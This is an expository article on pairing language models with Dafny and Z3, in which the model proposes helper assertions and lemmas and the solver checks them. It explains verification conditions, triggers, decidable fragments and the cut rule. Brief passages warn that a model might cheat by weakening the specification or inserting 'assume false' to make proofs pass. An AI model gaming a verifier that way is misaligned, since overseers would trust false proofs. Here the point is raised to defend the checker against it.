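# Language models as provers, SMT solvers as checkers: generating helper assertions and lemmas for program verification

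## What is the division of labour between the model and the verifier?

Program verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. Unlike testing, which tries only some inputs, a successful proof covers every input. Tools have automated much of this proving for decades, but an engineer regularly has to add an intermediate fact to the program before the tool can complete the proof. Finding these facts takes skill and a lot of time. Since about 2023, researchers have used large language models to propose them and the verification tool to determine which proposals to accept.

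Much of this work uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. When Rustan Leino of Microsoft Research introduced it in 2010, people traditionally wrote full proofs of correctness on paper or with interactive theorem provers such as Isabelle, in which a small kernel checks an explicit proof. In *Dafny*, Leino aimed to get these proofs from an SMT solver instead, which searches for a proof or a counterexample for logical formulas about integers, arrays, functions and similar objects.

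### A method and its contract

Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues (2025), in *MINIF2F-DAFNY*, introduce the language with a method that returns the larger of two integers. With the result named `larger`, it looks like this:

```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (larger: int)
  requires true
  ensures larger >= a && larger >= b
  ensures larger == a || larger == b
{
  if a >= b { larger := a; } else { larger := b; }
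}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition, which the caller must make true before the call. The precondition here is `true`, so Max accepts any two integers. The `ensures` lines are postconditions, which the body must make true by the time it returns and the caller may then rely on. Max needs both postconditions. With only the first, a body that returned |a| + |b| would also verify, because that sum is at least as large as either input.

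Dafny's official guide gives an example of a method that needs a precondition to verify. The method takes x and y and returns x + y as `more`, with a postcondition that `more` is greater than x. Without a precondition, the verifier correctly rejects the method because y could be zero or negative. Adding `requires 0 < y` makes it verify, but Dafny must then prove at every call that the y passed in is positive. When Dafny checks a caller, it uses only the called method's contract, not its body. This keeps each check small, but the caller's proof can't use anything missing from the contract.

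### From Dafny to Z3

Dafny translates the method and its contract into Boogie, an intermediate language. The Boogie tool turns the translated program into verification conditions, formulas whose truth guarantees that the method meets its contract. It then passes them to an SMT solver, by default Z3.

The calculation runs backwards from the postcondition. Write P for the precondition, s for the body and Q for the postcondition. The weakest precondition wp(s, Q) is the least demanding condition on the starting state under which s is certain to finish in a state where Q holds. The verification condition is then

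P ⟹ wp(s, Q)

For Max, P is just `true`, and wp(s, Q) has one part for each branch of the `if`, with the returned value substituted for `larger`:

```
(a >= b  ==>  a >= a && a >= b && (a == a || a == b))  &&
(a <  b  ==>  b >= a && b >= b && (b == a || b == b))
```

Z3 receives the negation of this formula and searches for integers that make the negation true. The first line is false only if a ≥ b and a < b, and the second only if a < b and b < a. No integers satisfy either pair of conditions, so the negation is unsatisfiable and Dafny reports the method as verified. If the programmer had mistakenly typed `a <= b` in the test, a = 0 and b = 1 would have satisfied the negation, and Dafny would have reported an error.

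Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and F*, a functional language that people have used for verified cryptography, are also solver-backed verifiers. All three tools turn an annotated program into formulas and use an SMT solver to prove them.

### What the engineer adds

Dafny's guide gives two possible causes of a failed verification. The code may not meet its specification, as with `more`, or it may meet the specification but the tool may be unable to prove it. According to the guide, telling the two apart can be hard.

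Mugnier, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *LAUREL*, take an example of the second kind from Dafny's standard library. The claim is that if one collects the elements of a sequence into a set, the set has at most as many members as the sequence has entries:

```
lemma LemmaCardinalityOfSet<T>(xs: seq<T>)
  ensures |ToSet(xs)| <= |xs|
{
  if |xs| == 0 {
  } else {
    assert ToSet(xs) == ToSet(DropLast(xs)) + {Last(xs)};
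    LemmaCardinalityOfSet(DropLast(xs));
  }
}
```

A lemma states a fact separately, and its body is the proof. This lemma is proved by induction, by calling itself on the sequence without its last entry and using the postcondition of that call as the induction hypothesis. A human reader would accept the proof without the `assert` line, but Z3 does not prove the non-empty case without an explicit statement of how the set for the whole sequence relates to the set for the shorter one.

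That line is a helper assertion, an intermediate fact that exists only to help the solver. The verifier must prove it before using it, which keeps the whole proof sound. If the engineer states and proves such a fact separately so that other proofs can use it, it is a helper lemma. Both are ghost code, the annotations and proof steps that the verifier reads and the compiler erases. According to Dafny's reference manual, the compiler erases specifications too. A model that may add only ghost code therefore cannot change what the running program does.

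A production system can need several times as much ghost code as executable code. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-year project at Amazon Web Services (AWS) to rewrite its authorization engine in Dafny. The engine decides whether to allow a customer's request, and it handles over a billion calls per second for more than 200 services. The team wrote a specification that matched the old Java engine, proved that a faster implementation met it, compiled the result to readable Java and deployed it in 2024. The new engine runs three times as fast as the old one. Its implementation takes up 2,751 lines of Dafny, while the specification and proof take up 11,570 and descriptions of the Java libraries another 1,557, which makes nearly five lines of supporting text for each line of implementation.

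Assertions make up 4 to 11% of the lines in the large industrial Dafny codebases that Mugnier and colleagues examined, far more than other kinds of hint. Line counts probably understate the burden, because they leave out the time spent studying failed proofs. They cite an industrial report on cryptographic verification, according to which this work takes most of the proof-engineering time. Still, specification, proof and implementation together took about a third of the effort on Amazon's engine, and the compiler and testing took the rest, so even a perfect source of helper assertions would have saved only part of that third.

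### Interactive proofs

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, has a precise account of a powerful party that finds proofs and a limited one that checks them. It starts with the class NP, the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that are quick to check. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) describes NP as a pair of machines, a prover and a verifier. The prover may take exponential time to produce a single string. The verifier must check that string in polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. For instance, to prove that a logical formula has a satisfying assignment, the prover sends the assignment and the verifier checks that it makes the formula true.

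They compared this to a proof written in a book, and asked what a verifier could learn from a proof explained in class, where the listener may interrupt. Their verifier can toss coins and ask questions over several rounds. The prover has, in their words, "infinite power". An interactive proof system has to meet two conditions for a statement of length n:

- If the statement is true, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − 1/nᵏ, for every k and all sufficiently large n.
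- If the statement is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/nᵏ, again for every k and sufficiently large n, whatever machine takes the prover's place.

*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) gives an example of how a weak verifier can catch a cheating prover with unlimited computing power. A number y is a quadratic residue modulo x if some square leaves the same remainder as y on division by x. Suppose the prover claims that y is *not* a residue. The verifier picks n random numbers and squares each one. For each square it tosses a coin and, on tails, multiplies the square by y. It sends the remainders modulo x to the prover, which must name every coin toss. If the claim is true, the multiplied numbers are non-residues and the others are residues, so a sufficiently powerful prover can tell them apart. If the claim is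 false, both kinds are random residues that no prover can tell apart, so the prover can only guess, and it gets all n tosses right with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

Babai (1985) independently developed a similar system in *Trading Group Theory for Randomness*. Babai and Moran (1988) later presented it as a game between Merlin, who has supernatural intellect, and King Arthur, who recognises this but does not trust him. Merlin sees Arthur's coin tosses, unlike the prover in the other system. If Merlin sends one message and Arthur tosses no coins, the game defines the class NP.

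"Unbounded prover, bounded verifier" is a useful description of the division of labour between the model and the verifier. People who pair a language model with Dafny are borrowing this description, and it fits some parts of their setup better than others.

### How far the comparison goes

The second condition is the one that carries over. It applies to every possible prover, so the verifier needs no information about the one it is checking. A language model's output can contain a misstated library function, confident nonsense or even an attempt to cheat, and the verifier still applies the same standard. The guarantee depends on the verifier being correct and the statement staying fixed. In an interactive proof, both machines read the same input. The specification is the equivalent in Dafny, so the comparison no longer holds if the model can weaken the specification unnoticed.

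The first condition, that every true statement is accepted, does not carry over to language models. The theory guarantees it by assuming a prover with unlimited computing power, although Goldwasser and colleagues report a result by Feldman that polynomial memory and unlimited time are enough. A language model has a limited budget of attempts and text, so it may fail to prove a provable lemma, and we learn little about the lemma from that failure.

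A helper assertion also gives the verifier less than an NP proof does. An NP proof contains everything the verifier needs, and checking it is a routine calculation. A helper assertion is only a fragment of a proof. With the set lemma above, Z3 still has to prove the asserted equation and then derive the postcondition from it. Bakšys and colleagues draw a similar contrast with interactive theorem provers, which have an explicit proof to check, while Dafny has only guidance for a search. The verifier in this arrangement therefore does a good deal of the proving itself.

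An SMT solver's search has no polynomial bound. No algorithm can settle every formula that mixes quantifiers with integer arithmetic, so in practice the tools stop after a fixed amount of time or work. Dafny can therefore reject a true and useful helper because Z3 ran out of time on it, whereas an NP verifier rejects a string only if it is not a valid proof.

I think NP is a better comparison than interactive proofs for the division of labour between a model and Dafny, even though the model responds to Dafny's error messages over several rounds.

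In the quadratic-residue example, the interaction convinces the verifier because the prover cannot predict the verifier's questions. Dafny uses no randomness, so an all-powerful prover could work out every error message in advance and send only a finished file. That file would be just as convincing, because anyone can run the verifier on it without seeing the conversation that produced it. A language model cannot work out the errors in advance, so it uses the conversation to find the file.

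### Proof-carrying code

Engineers had a working version of the untrusted prover in the 1990s. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes how an operating system's kernel can safely run packet filters from applications it has no reason to trust. Packet filters are small programs that pick out the network traffic an application wants. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and the application supplies the filter's machine code with a formal proof that the code obeys the policy. The kernel checked the proof once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and then ran the filter with no further checks.

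Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) sets out the method in detail. The recipient computes a verification condition from the code. The producer must supply a proof of that condition and any loop invariants, which are properties that hold before a loop and after every pass through it. The proof checker is so simple that a naive implementation fits in a couple of pages. The scheme needs no cryptography, because if someone tampers with the code or the proof, either the check fails or the altered code still obeys the policy. The packet filters, written in hand-tuned assembly language, ran ten times as fast as equivalents in the interpreted filter language then in common use.

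In proof-carrying code, producing the proofs was the hard part. Necula used a very simple theorem prover but thought this approach was unlikely to scale to programs of realistic size. He had more hope for compilers that would generate proofs during compilation. Language models could also produce the proofs, and their unreliability need not disqualify them, because proof-carrying code checks each proof instead of trusting its producer.

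Necula's recipient gets a complete proof and runs a tiny checker, whereas Dafny gets hints and runs Z3, a large and complicated program. Z3 therefore belongs to the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to be reliable. This matters because, as *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (Kirsch, 2026) points out, one can run a program to check a solver's claim that a particular input makes it fail, but not to check a claim that no such input exists. Every "verified" from Dafny is a claim of the second kind. In *ProofSketcher* (Kommuru, Khanvilkar and Parekh, 2026), which stays closer to Necula's design, a language model writes a proof sketch, and any outside solver that fills a gap must return a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a simpler program can check.

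### Propose, check, accept or reject

Laurel, the tool that Mugnier and colleagues built for Dafny, runs the basic cycle in a plain form:

1. Dafny checks a lemma and reports an error.
2. Laurel marks a likely place for the missing assertion and prompts a language model to fill it in.
3. Laurel puts the model's assertion into the lemma and runs Dafny again.
4. If the lemma verifies, the assertion stays. If it does not, Laurel tries another one, up to ten in all.

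An assertion passes the third step only if Dafny can prove it and can then use it to verify the rest of the lemma. A true assertion that doesn't help prove the postcondition therefore fails. Laurel uses the same prompt for every attempt, so the model gets no information about earlier failures. Other systems use a repair loop, in which they send the new error message to the model and have it revise its proposal.

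## How does the solver check a program, and when does it give up?

Laurel keeps or discards an assertion based on a single result from Dafny. Calculating the verification conditions behind that result is mechanical and always finishes, but Z3's search for a proof may not finish because of the kinds of formulas that programs produce.

### Working backwards through a loop

Weakest preconditions follow from a short list of rules, one for each kind of statement. The documentation of Ivy, a verification tool for distributed protocols, gives these three for programs without loops. R is the condition that must hold afterwards:

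```
wp(y := e, R)             =  R with e in place of y
wp(S; T, R)               =  wp(S, wp(T, R))
wp(if C {S} else {T}, R)  =  (C ==> wp(S, R)) && (!C ==> wp(T, R))
```

For instance, for x > 5 to hold after `x := x + 1`, x + 1 > 5 must hold before it. In a sequence of statements, the calculation starts with the last one and uses each result as the postcondition of the statement before it. Strictly speaking, Ivy's rules give the weakest *liberal* precondition, which guarantees R only if the statement terminates, so termination must be checked separately. *Generating Loop Invariants for Program Verification by Transformation* (2017) credits the idea of the weakest liberal precondition to Edsger Dijkstra.

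Loops need something more, because the number of passes can depend on the input and there is then no fixed sequence of statements to work back through. The engineer therefore supplies a loop invariant. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EXVERUS*, illustrate this with a Verus function that adds up the numbers from 1 to n. In Dafny it looks like this:

```
method SumTo(n: int) returns (s: int)
  requires 0 <= n
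  ensures s == n * (n + 1) / 2
{
  s := 0;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant i <= n                  // i never passes n
    invariant s == i * (i + 1) / 2    // s is the sum so far
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

With the invariant in place, three conditions are enough, however many passes the loop makes:

```
start:  0 <= n
          ==>  0 <= n && 0 == 0 * (0 + 1) / 2

pass:   i <= n && s == i * (i + 1) / 2 && i < n
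          ==>  i + 1 <= n && s + (i + 1) == (i + 1) * (i + 2) / 2

exit:   i <= n && s == i * (i + 1) / 2 && !(i < n)
          ==>  s == n * (n + 1) / 2
```

At the start, i and s are both 0, so the invariant comes down to the precondition and 0 = 0.

The condition for a pass comes from the loop body. Going back through `s := s + i` turns the formula for s into s + i = i(i + 1)/2. Going back through `i := i + 1` then puts i + 1 wherever i stood, which gives s + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2. The condition assumes that s = i(i + 1)/2, so the left-hand side is

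i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i(i + 1) + 2(i + 1))/2 = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2

as required. To check one pass with numbers, take n = 5 and suppose that the pass begins with i = 3 and s = 6, which is 3 × 4 / 2. The body raises i to 4 and s to 10, which is 4 × 5 / 2.

The condition covers every pass because it ranges over all values of i and s that satisfy the invariant. In *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*, Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan (2025) built a verification condition generator for a subset of Dafny and proved it correct. For a summing loop like this one, their exit condition ranges over the sum and i but not over n, because the body never assigns to n. Facts about n therefore still hold after the loop, even if the invariant doesn't state them.

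At exit, i is at most n and not less than n, so i = n and the invariant becomes the postcondition. This step needs the line `invariant i <= n`. Without it, n = 3, i = 5 and s = 15 would satisfy everything the exit condition assumes but violate the postcondition, since 15 is not 3 × 4 / 2. The loop never reaches those values, but the exit condition contains no information about the loop except the invariant.

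An invariant also has to fit the order of the statements. Nezamabadi and colleagues start i at 1 and add it to the sum before increasing it, so their invariant is sum = (i − 1)i/2. The formula i(i + 1)/2 would fail at the start, when it equals 1 and the sum is 0. For termination, Dafny guesses a quantity that shrinks, here n − i, and proves that each pass through the loop reduces it and that it never drops below zero.

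### Searching for a counterexample

As with Max, Z3 looks for values that make the negation of each condition true. Such a set of values is called a model. For the exit condition, it would have to satisfy all of these:

```
i <= n      !(i < n)      s == i * (i + 1) / 2      s != n * (n + 1) / 2
```

The first two constraints imply i = n, and the last two then contradict each other. The negation is therefore unsatisfiable, so the exit condition holds for all integers.

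Most conditions also contain alternatives that the solver has to search through. An SMT solver divides this work between a SAT solver, which handles "and", "or" and "not", and separate modules for theories such as arithmetic. The SAT solver treats a statement like i < n as a variable that is either true or false. It looks for an assignment of these values that satisfies the logical structure of the formula, and the theory modules check whether the assignment is consistent. If a module finds a contradiction, it returns a clause that rules out that combination of values, and the search continues. The search ends when every module accepts an assignment or when the SAT solver has ruled all of them out.

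Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Sundance*, follow one condition through their own solver. A Verus function goes through a vector `a` and keeps an upper bound `ub` on the elements so far. On each pass, it replaces `ub` with a[i] if a[i] is larger. The invariant is that `ub` is at least as large as every element before position i. If a pass could break it, some element before position i + 1 would exceed the new bound. The solver refutes this as follows:

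1. It gives the offending position a name, j₀, so that 0 ≤ j₀ < i + 1 and a[j₀] is greater than the new bound.
2. The SAT solver splits the problem on whether j₀ < i. It also splits on whether a[i] > ub, which determines the new bound.
3. If j₀ < i, the solver applies the old invariant to j₀ and gets a[j₀] ≤ ub. The new bound is at least as large as `ub`, so the arithmetic module reports a contradiction.
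4. Otherwise i ≤ j₀ < i + 1, and for integers this means j₀ = i. The equality module concludes that a[j₀] = a[i]. The new bound is at least a[i], which is again a contradiction.

Shah and colleagues show a simplified query of under 30 lines. The real query has about 6,000 lines because Verus adds a long prelude of axioms about vectors and other standard constructs.

### What a solver can always settle

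It is common to hear that SMT solvers are "decidable", or that they simply decide whether a formula is true. Decidability is a property of a class of formulas, though, and not of a solver. A class is decidable if some algorithm gives the correct answer in finite time for every formula in it. Four classes that matter for programs are decidable as long as the formulas contain no quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists"):

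- **Linear integer arithmetic** has addition, comparison and multiplication by constants.
- **Uninterpreted functions** are functions with only one known property, that equal inputs give equal outputs.
- **Arrays** come with rules for reading and writing. After a write at position k, a read at k gives the new value and a read anywhere else gives the old one.
- **Bit-vectors** are machine words of a fixed width. They have finitely many values, so in principle a solver could try them all.

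A solver can be slow even when the problem is decidable. Quantifier-free linear arithmetic is NP-complete, and every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case, although according to Ivy's documentation solvers almost always cope with a moderate number of variables. Statements that mix two theories can also be hard for the solver. Dafny's guide to verification performance gives the example that clearing the lowest bit of a 32-bit word never makes the word larger. Dafny proves this when the whole statement is about bit-vectors, but not when the statement converts the result back to an integer.

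Multiplying two variables takes a formula out of linear arithmetic. No algorithm can decide every such formula over the integers, so Z3 relies on heuristics and, according to Dafny's guide, frequently gives up. *The Design of an Interactive Proof Mode for Dafny* (Ciobâcă, Mercas and colleagues, 2025) uses the lemma that x(x + 1) is even. The lemma is true because one of any two consecutive integers is even, but Dafny does not prove it without help.

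The summing loop contains the same product and verifies anyway. The algebra suggests a reason. After one multiplies out the condition for a pass, its only nonlinear term is i × i. Put an arbitrary integer m in place of that term, and the equation becomes

(m + i)/2 + (i + 1) = (m + 3i + 2)/2

where the division rounds down. This is true for every m, because adding 2(i + 1) to a number before halving it adds exactly i + 1 afterwards. Linear arithmetic is therefore enough. The same replacement turns the evenness lemma into the claim that m + x is even, which is false for m = 0 and x = 1, so a proof of the lemma has to use some fact about squares. Undecidability rules out a method that works for all nonlinear formulas, but a solver can still prove many of them immediately.

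Quantifiers are the more common obstacle. Linear arithmetic with quantifiers is decidable, but adding uninterpreted functions makes it undecidable, and verifiers use quantifiers and functions together for almost everything. Shah and colleagues describe verification queries as "dominated by quantifiers", which express function definitions, the behaviour of collections and many loop invariants. Although the evenness lemma is about a single integer, it reaches Z3 in a file with around 1,000 axioms. One is that, for every object, the empty set does not contain it.

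Sundance does not support nonlinear arithmetic, bit-vectors or strings, but it could accept 93.0% of the Dafny queries and 91.3% of the newer Verus queries that its developers collected. However, those queries come from finished projects, and engineers who know that nonlinear arithmetic causes trouble tend to avoid it, so it probably comes up more often during development than in the final code.

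### Triggers

A statement about all integers has infinitely many instances, and the solver can use only finitely many of them. In first-order logic without arithmetic, by Herbrand's theorem, every contradictory set of formulas has a finite set of instances that is also contradictory, but the theorem does not identify those instances. If there is no contradiction, the solver may go on producing instances forever.

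Verifiers deal with this by attaching a trigger, a pattern such as f(x), to each quantified formula. When a matching term appears, say f(3), the solver adds the formula's instance for x = 3. In this technique, called E-matching, a term also matches if the solver has already found it equal to one that does.

Bai, Hawblitzel and Lattuada (2025), in *Tunable Automation in Automated Program Verification*, show how the choice of trigger can make a mathematically trivial proof fail. In their example, a Verus proof has a sequence `s` of at least five integers and a precondition that `is_even(s.index(i))` holds for every valid position `i`. The goal is to prove that `s.index(3)` leaves no remainder on division by 2. If the trigger is `is_even(s.index(i))`, the proof fails because the goal uses the remainder operator directly, so the term `is_even(s.index(3))` never appears and the solver never creates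 the one instance it needs. If the trigger is `s.index(i)`, the proof succeeds because the goal contains `s.index(3)`.

More permissive triggers have a price, as Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, show with three formulas:

```
forall x.  f(x + 1) > f(x)        trigger: f(x)
f(0) > 0
f(3) < 0
```

The term f(0) matches the trigger and gives f(1) > f(0). This instance contains the new term f(1), which gives f(2) > f(1), and f(2) then gives f(3) > f(2). Together they make f(3) positive, but the last formula makes it negative, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". Without the last formula there would be no contradiction, and the chain would continue through f(4), f(5) and so on without end, which is called a matching loop.

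Solvers therefore limit the length of such chains. A limit of three is enough for the proof above, but with a limit of one, the chain stops too early and the solver returns "unknown". Raising the limit can slow the solver down. If each instance creates two new terms that fit the trigger, the number of instances roughly doubles with each step. According to Cebeci and colleagues, the solver returns "unknown" when it has too few instances and times out when it has too many.

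Verifiers differ in how readily they let the solver instantiate quantified facts. Bai and colleagues describe Dafny's triggers as designed to spare newcomers from writing hints, while Verus limits instantiation to get answers quickly. They counted 49 facts about sequences, sets and other collections that Dafny always gives the solver and Verus leaves out by default.

Z3 also has a method, model-based quantifier instantiation, that does not depend on the form of the terms. According to *LLM-Guided Quantified SMT Solving over Uninterpreted Functions* (2026), the solver builds a candidate model from the quantifier-free formulas and tests the quantified formulas against it. When a quantified formula fails, the solver instantiates it with the values that made it fail. Program verifiers, including Dafny, typically switch this method off.

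### Proved, not proved, or out of time

By default, Dafny combines everything it has to prove about a definition into one batch, and each batch can succeed, fail or time out.

A batch succeeds if Z3 finds the negated condition unsatisfiable, as it did for Max.

If the batch fails, Dafny marks the place in the program and describes the condition that was being checked there. The message looks much the same whether the program is wrong, Z3 has missed a proof (as with the lemma about x(x + 1)), or the program is right but an annotation is too weak. For example, when `i <= n` is missing from the summing loop, the exit condition is false, although the method always returns the correct sum.

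A failed proof therefore does not mean that the condition is false. When a false condition involves quantifiers, the solver often cannot produce a counterexample, because reaching the end of its instances without a contradiction does not show that a model exists. Yang and colleagues tried to get a counterexample for a Verus function that finds the largest element of a vector, after the verifier reported that the invariant did not hold at the end of the loop body. The query ran to 7,083 lines, and Z3 returned "unknown" with a log of 3,130 lines. From the log, they recovered a partial model with a vector of length 1,681 and i = 537, in which most of the elements had no particular value. Verus's developers have since decided to drop support for counterexamples because the values misled people.

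A timeout is even less informative. The condition may be false, it may be true but hard to prove, or it may be easy to prove but the solver spent its time on irrelevant quantifier instances. By default, Dafny reports only which definition timed out. The option `--isolate-assertions` puts each assertion in its own batch, which shows where the solver got stuck.

When an assertion is rejected in a language model's repair loop, it may therefore be false, or it may be true and Z3 failed to prove it. Deleting the assertion is right in the first case, but in the second it may be better to keep it and add a smaller step before it.

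### Staying inside a decidable fragment

Some tools avoid the ambiguity by restricting what people may write. *Ivy* (McMillan and Padon, 2020) describes a verifier that, before attempting a proof, checks whether each verification condition lies in a fragment of logic that Z3 can decide. If a condition lies outside the fragment, Ivy points to the formulas responsible and the engineer has to change them. If a condition inside the fragment is false, Z3 returns a genuine finite counter-model, which Ivy turns into an execution that violates the invariant or guarantee. Z3 therefore proves every true condition in the fragment unless it runs out of time or memory. *Local Reasoning for Parameterized First Order Protocols* (2019) gives this as the difference between Ivy and Dafny, stating that an Ivy proof never gets stuck inside the decision procedure.

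The core of the fragment is effectively propositional logic, or EPR. An EPR formula puts all its "there exists" quantifiers before its "for all" quantifiers and contains no function symbols. If the only named objects are a, b and c, a formula about all X and Y has nine instances, and the solver can check every one. Adding even one function f from the objects' type to itself would create infinitely many instances, because the solver would also have to consider f(a), f(f(a)) and so on.

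Ivy also accepts functions between different types if no chain of them leads back to the type it started from. With one object x of type t, a function f from t to u and a function g from u to v, the only terms that can be built are x, f(x) and g(f(x)). The same rule applies to statements of the form "for every X there is a Y", because the solver replaces the unknown Y with a function of X.

This rule excludes some ordinary statements, such as McMillan and Padon's example that every employee of a company has a manager. The manager is also an employee and so has a manager too, and the chain of terms need not end. Ivy therefore rejects the axiom as a general fact. The engineer can instead hide it from the automatic proof and apply it by hand to the one employee in question, a kind of hint that the fragment otherwise makes unnecessary.

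Losing arithmetic is a larger sacrifice, because EPR cannot express n(n + 1)/2 and so cannot state the specification of the summing loop. Ivy's full fragment allows some arithmetic, and a module can use the integers internally while exposing only a few properties of their ordering to the rest of the program. Distributed protocols fit this style fairly well, but even their descriptions have to be adapted. *Paxos Made EPR* (2017) deals with Paxos, a family of protocols that let a group of computers agree on a value even if some of them fail. The natural descriptions of these protocols refer to the sizes of sets, use arithmetic and alternate "for all" with "there exists", so the paper gives a systematic way to transform each description until checking its invariant is decidable. The paper also presents the first formal verifications of Vertical Paxos, Fast Paxos and Stoppable Paxos.

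A restriction to decidable logic is harder to accept for general software. Bai and colleagues write that it often prevents developers from describing a program and its specification in the most natural way, and that program verifiers therefore allow an undecidable logic.

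## Why does a helper assertion or lemma make a failed proof succeed?

Because Dafny allows an undecidable logic, Z3 sometimes fails to find a proof that one more line would complete. In `LemmaCardinalityOfSet`, from Dafny's standard library, that line is an equation most people would think too obvious to write.

### An equation the solver would not try

The lemma states that the set of a sequence's elements has at most as many members as the sequence has entries. The proof of the non-empty case has two lines, in which `+` means the union of two sets:

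```
assert ToSet(xs) == ToSet(DropLast(xs)) + {Last(xs)};
LemmaCardinalityOfSet(DropLast(xs));
```

If xs = [3, 5, 3], removing the last entry leaves [3, 5], so the assertion becomes {3, 5} = {3, 5} ∪ {3}, which is true because {3, 5} already contains 3. The recursive call establishes that the set for [3, 5] has at most two members. Adding one element increases a set's size by at most one, so the set for xs has at most three members, and xs has three entries.

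The argument is the same for every non-empty sequence:

```
|ToSet(xs)|  =   |ToSet(DropLast(xs)) + {Last(xs)}|    by the assertion
             <=  |ToSet(DropLast(xs))| + 1             adding one element
             <=  |DropLast(xs)| + 1                    by the recursive call
             =   |xs|
```

Mugnier and colleagues attribute the failure without the assertion to reasoning that is too complex for the solver. The triggers on Dafny's set axioms suggest a more specific reason. In Eiffel's library of finite sets, which takes its axioms from Dafny, the trigger for the fact about the size of a one-element set is the term for that size, so the solver uses the fact only when such a term appears. Dafny treats facts about the size of a union in the same way. Without the assertion, the goal and the induction hypothesis mention `ToSet(xs)` and `ToSet(DropLast(xs))` but no union, so Z3 has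 nothing to connect the sizes of the two sets. It could assign 4 to |ToSet(xs)|, 3 to |xs|, and 2 to both sizes for the shorter sequence, and those facts alone would not rule this out.

The assertion introduces the union. Z3 can prove the equation just by comparing members, since every entry of `xs` is either the last one or an earlier one. Once the equation is proved, `ToSet(xs)` matches the trigger because it is equal to a union. Z3 can then apply the fact about the size of unions and finish the proof with linear arithmetic.

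Dafny's guide to verification performance has an even smaller example. An element u is a unit of an operation ∘ if u ∘ x = x and x ∘ u = x for every x. An operation has at most one unit, because if u and v are both units, then u = u ∘ v = v. Dafny cannot prove this from an empty body, but it succeeds after `assert unit1 == bop(unit1, unit2)`, where `bop` is ∘ and `unit1` and `unit2` are u and v. The first attempt probably fails because a term is again missing. The goal u = v does not contain ∘, so the solver has no term to use with the facts about all x. The assertion adds the term u ∘ v, which equals v because u is a unit and equals u because v is a unit.

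Dafny's developers could build in more of these facts, but they have chosen not to. The Dafny FAQ discusses a lemma that fails until someone asserts `s[..|s|] == s`, which means that the first |s| elements of a sequence s, where |s| is its length, are s itself. According to the FAQ, trying to provide every seemingly obvious fact would be an endless task and would lead to trigger loops, unstable proofs and poor performance. The engineer therefore has to assert some obvious facts where the proof needs them.

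### Why a bad helper cannot prove a false statement

The argument for soundness needs one more rule for working backwards through a program. For a condition R to hold after an assertion, the verifier must prove both the assertion and R:

```
wp(assert A, R)  =  A && R
```

Let W be the weakest precondition of the original body, so that the original verification condition is P ⟹ W. With `assert A` at the start of the body, the condition becomes

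P ⟹ A ∧ W

Every state that satisfies A ∧ W also satisfies W, so a proof of the new condition is also a proof of the old one, regardless of where A came from. The argument also covers an assertion in the middle of the body, because strengthening a later condition can only strengthen the weakest precondition at the start.

Suppose a model generates `ToSet(xs) == ToSet(DropLast(xs))` for the set lemma. This holds for [3, 5, 3] but not for [3, 5], where the two sets are {3, 5} and {3}, so the new condition is false and a correct solver cannot prove it. If the model generates something true but irrelevant, such as `|xs| >= 0`, the attempt only wastes time, and the lemma still fails because the fact about the union is still missing.

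The guide warns that a solver with too many irrelevant facts can spend its time on fruitless reasoning, so a useless helper assertion left in the file may make a working proof fail. It still cannot make a false statement verify.

The argument has conditions of its own, apart from the correctness of the verifier. The specification and the executable code must stay the same. If a model changes the postcondition, W becomes a different formula, and proving it tells us nothing about the original. The verifier must also prove A rather than take it on trust. Dafny's `assume` statement does the latter, and its rule is

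```
wp(assume A, R)  =  A ==> R
```

After `assume A`, the verifier only has to prove that A implies R, which is easier than proving R. If A is `false`, the implication is true whatever R is, so everything after `assume false` verifies. Dafny cannot prove one of the bit-vector lemmas in its own guide, so the guide uses `assume false` to make the lemma pass the automatic check on its examples. A tool that accepts a model's proofs therefore has to reject such bypasses as well as run the verifier.

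### The cut rule

Adding A gives the solver more to prove. It helps because A ∧ W is equivalent to A ∧ (A ⟹ W), so the solver may use A while it proves W. The work splits into two queries:

```
P       ==>  A
P && A  ==>  W
```

Each query can be much easier than the original. In the set lemma, one query is about which elements belong to a set, and the other is about sizes.

Logicians call this step a cut. They write Γ ⊢ A to mean that A follows from the assumptions Γ, and the cut rule is

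```
Γ ⊢ A        Δ, A ⊢ C
---------------------
      Γ, Δ ⊢ C
```

If Γ and Δ are both the precondition P, and C is W, the rule's premises (above the line) are the two queries, and its conclusion (below the line) is the original verification condition. The intermediate fact A does not appear in the conclusion. With no other assumptions, the rule is essentially modus ponens, which derives C from A and "A implies C" (Pudlak 1998, *The Lengths of Proofs*). The interactive theorem prover Lean has the same step, called `have` (Aryal 2026, *Studying proof data with proof theory*).

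Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1935 that anything provable in first-order logic with cuts can also be proved without them. This suits automated search because, as *CERES in Propositional Proof Schemata* (2017) explains, a search without cuts may need only formulas that come from breaking up the goal. To make a cut, the prover has to pick a formula from infinitely many candidates, and that formula may have no obvious relation to the goal. A person or a language model can supply the formula.

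### How long proofs become without lemmas

Removing cuts from a proof can make it superexponentially longer. Buss (2012), in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination*, credits the original proofs of this result to Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov. Pudlak and Buss both use a construction that is simple enough to follow with small numbers.

Suppose we know only that a property I of whole numbers satisfies I(0) and that I(x) implies I(x + 1) for every x. The goal is to prove I(1024). A direct proof uses the implication 1,024 times and cannot skip a step. If it left out the step from 600 to 601, I could be true up to 600 and false from 601 on. Every implication the proof used would still hold, but I(1024) would be false.

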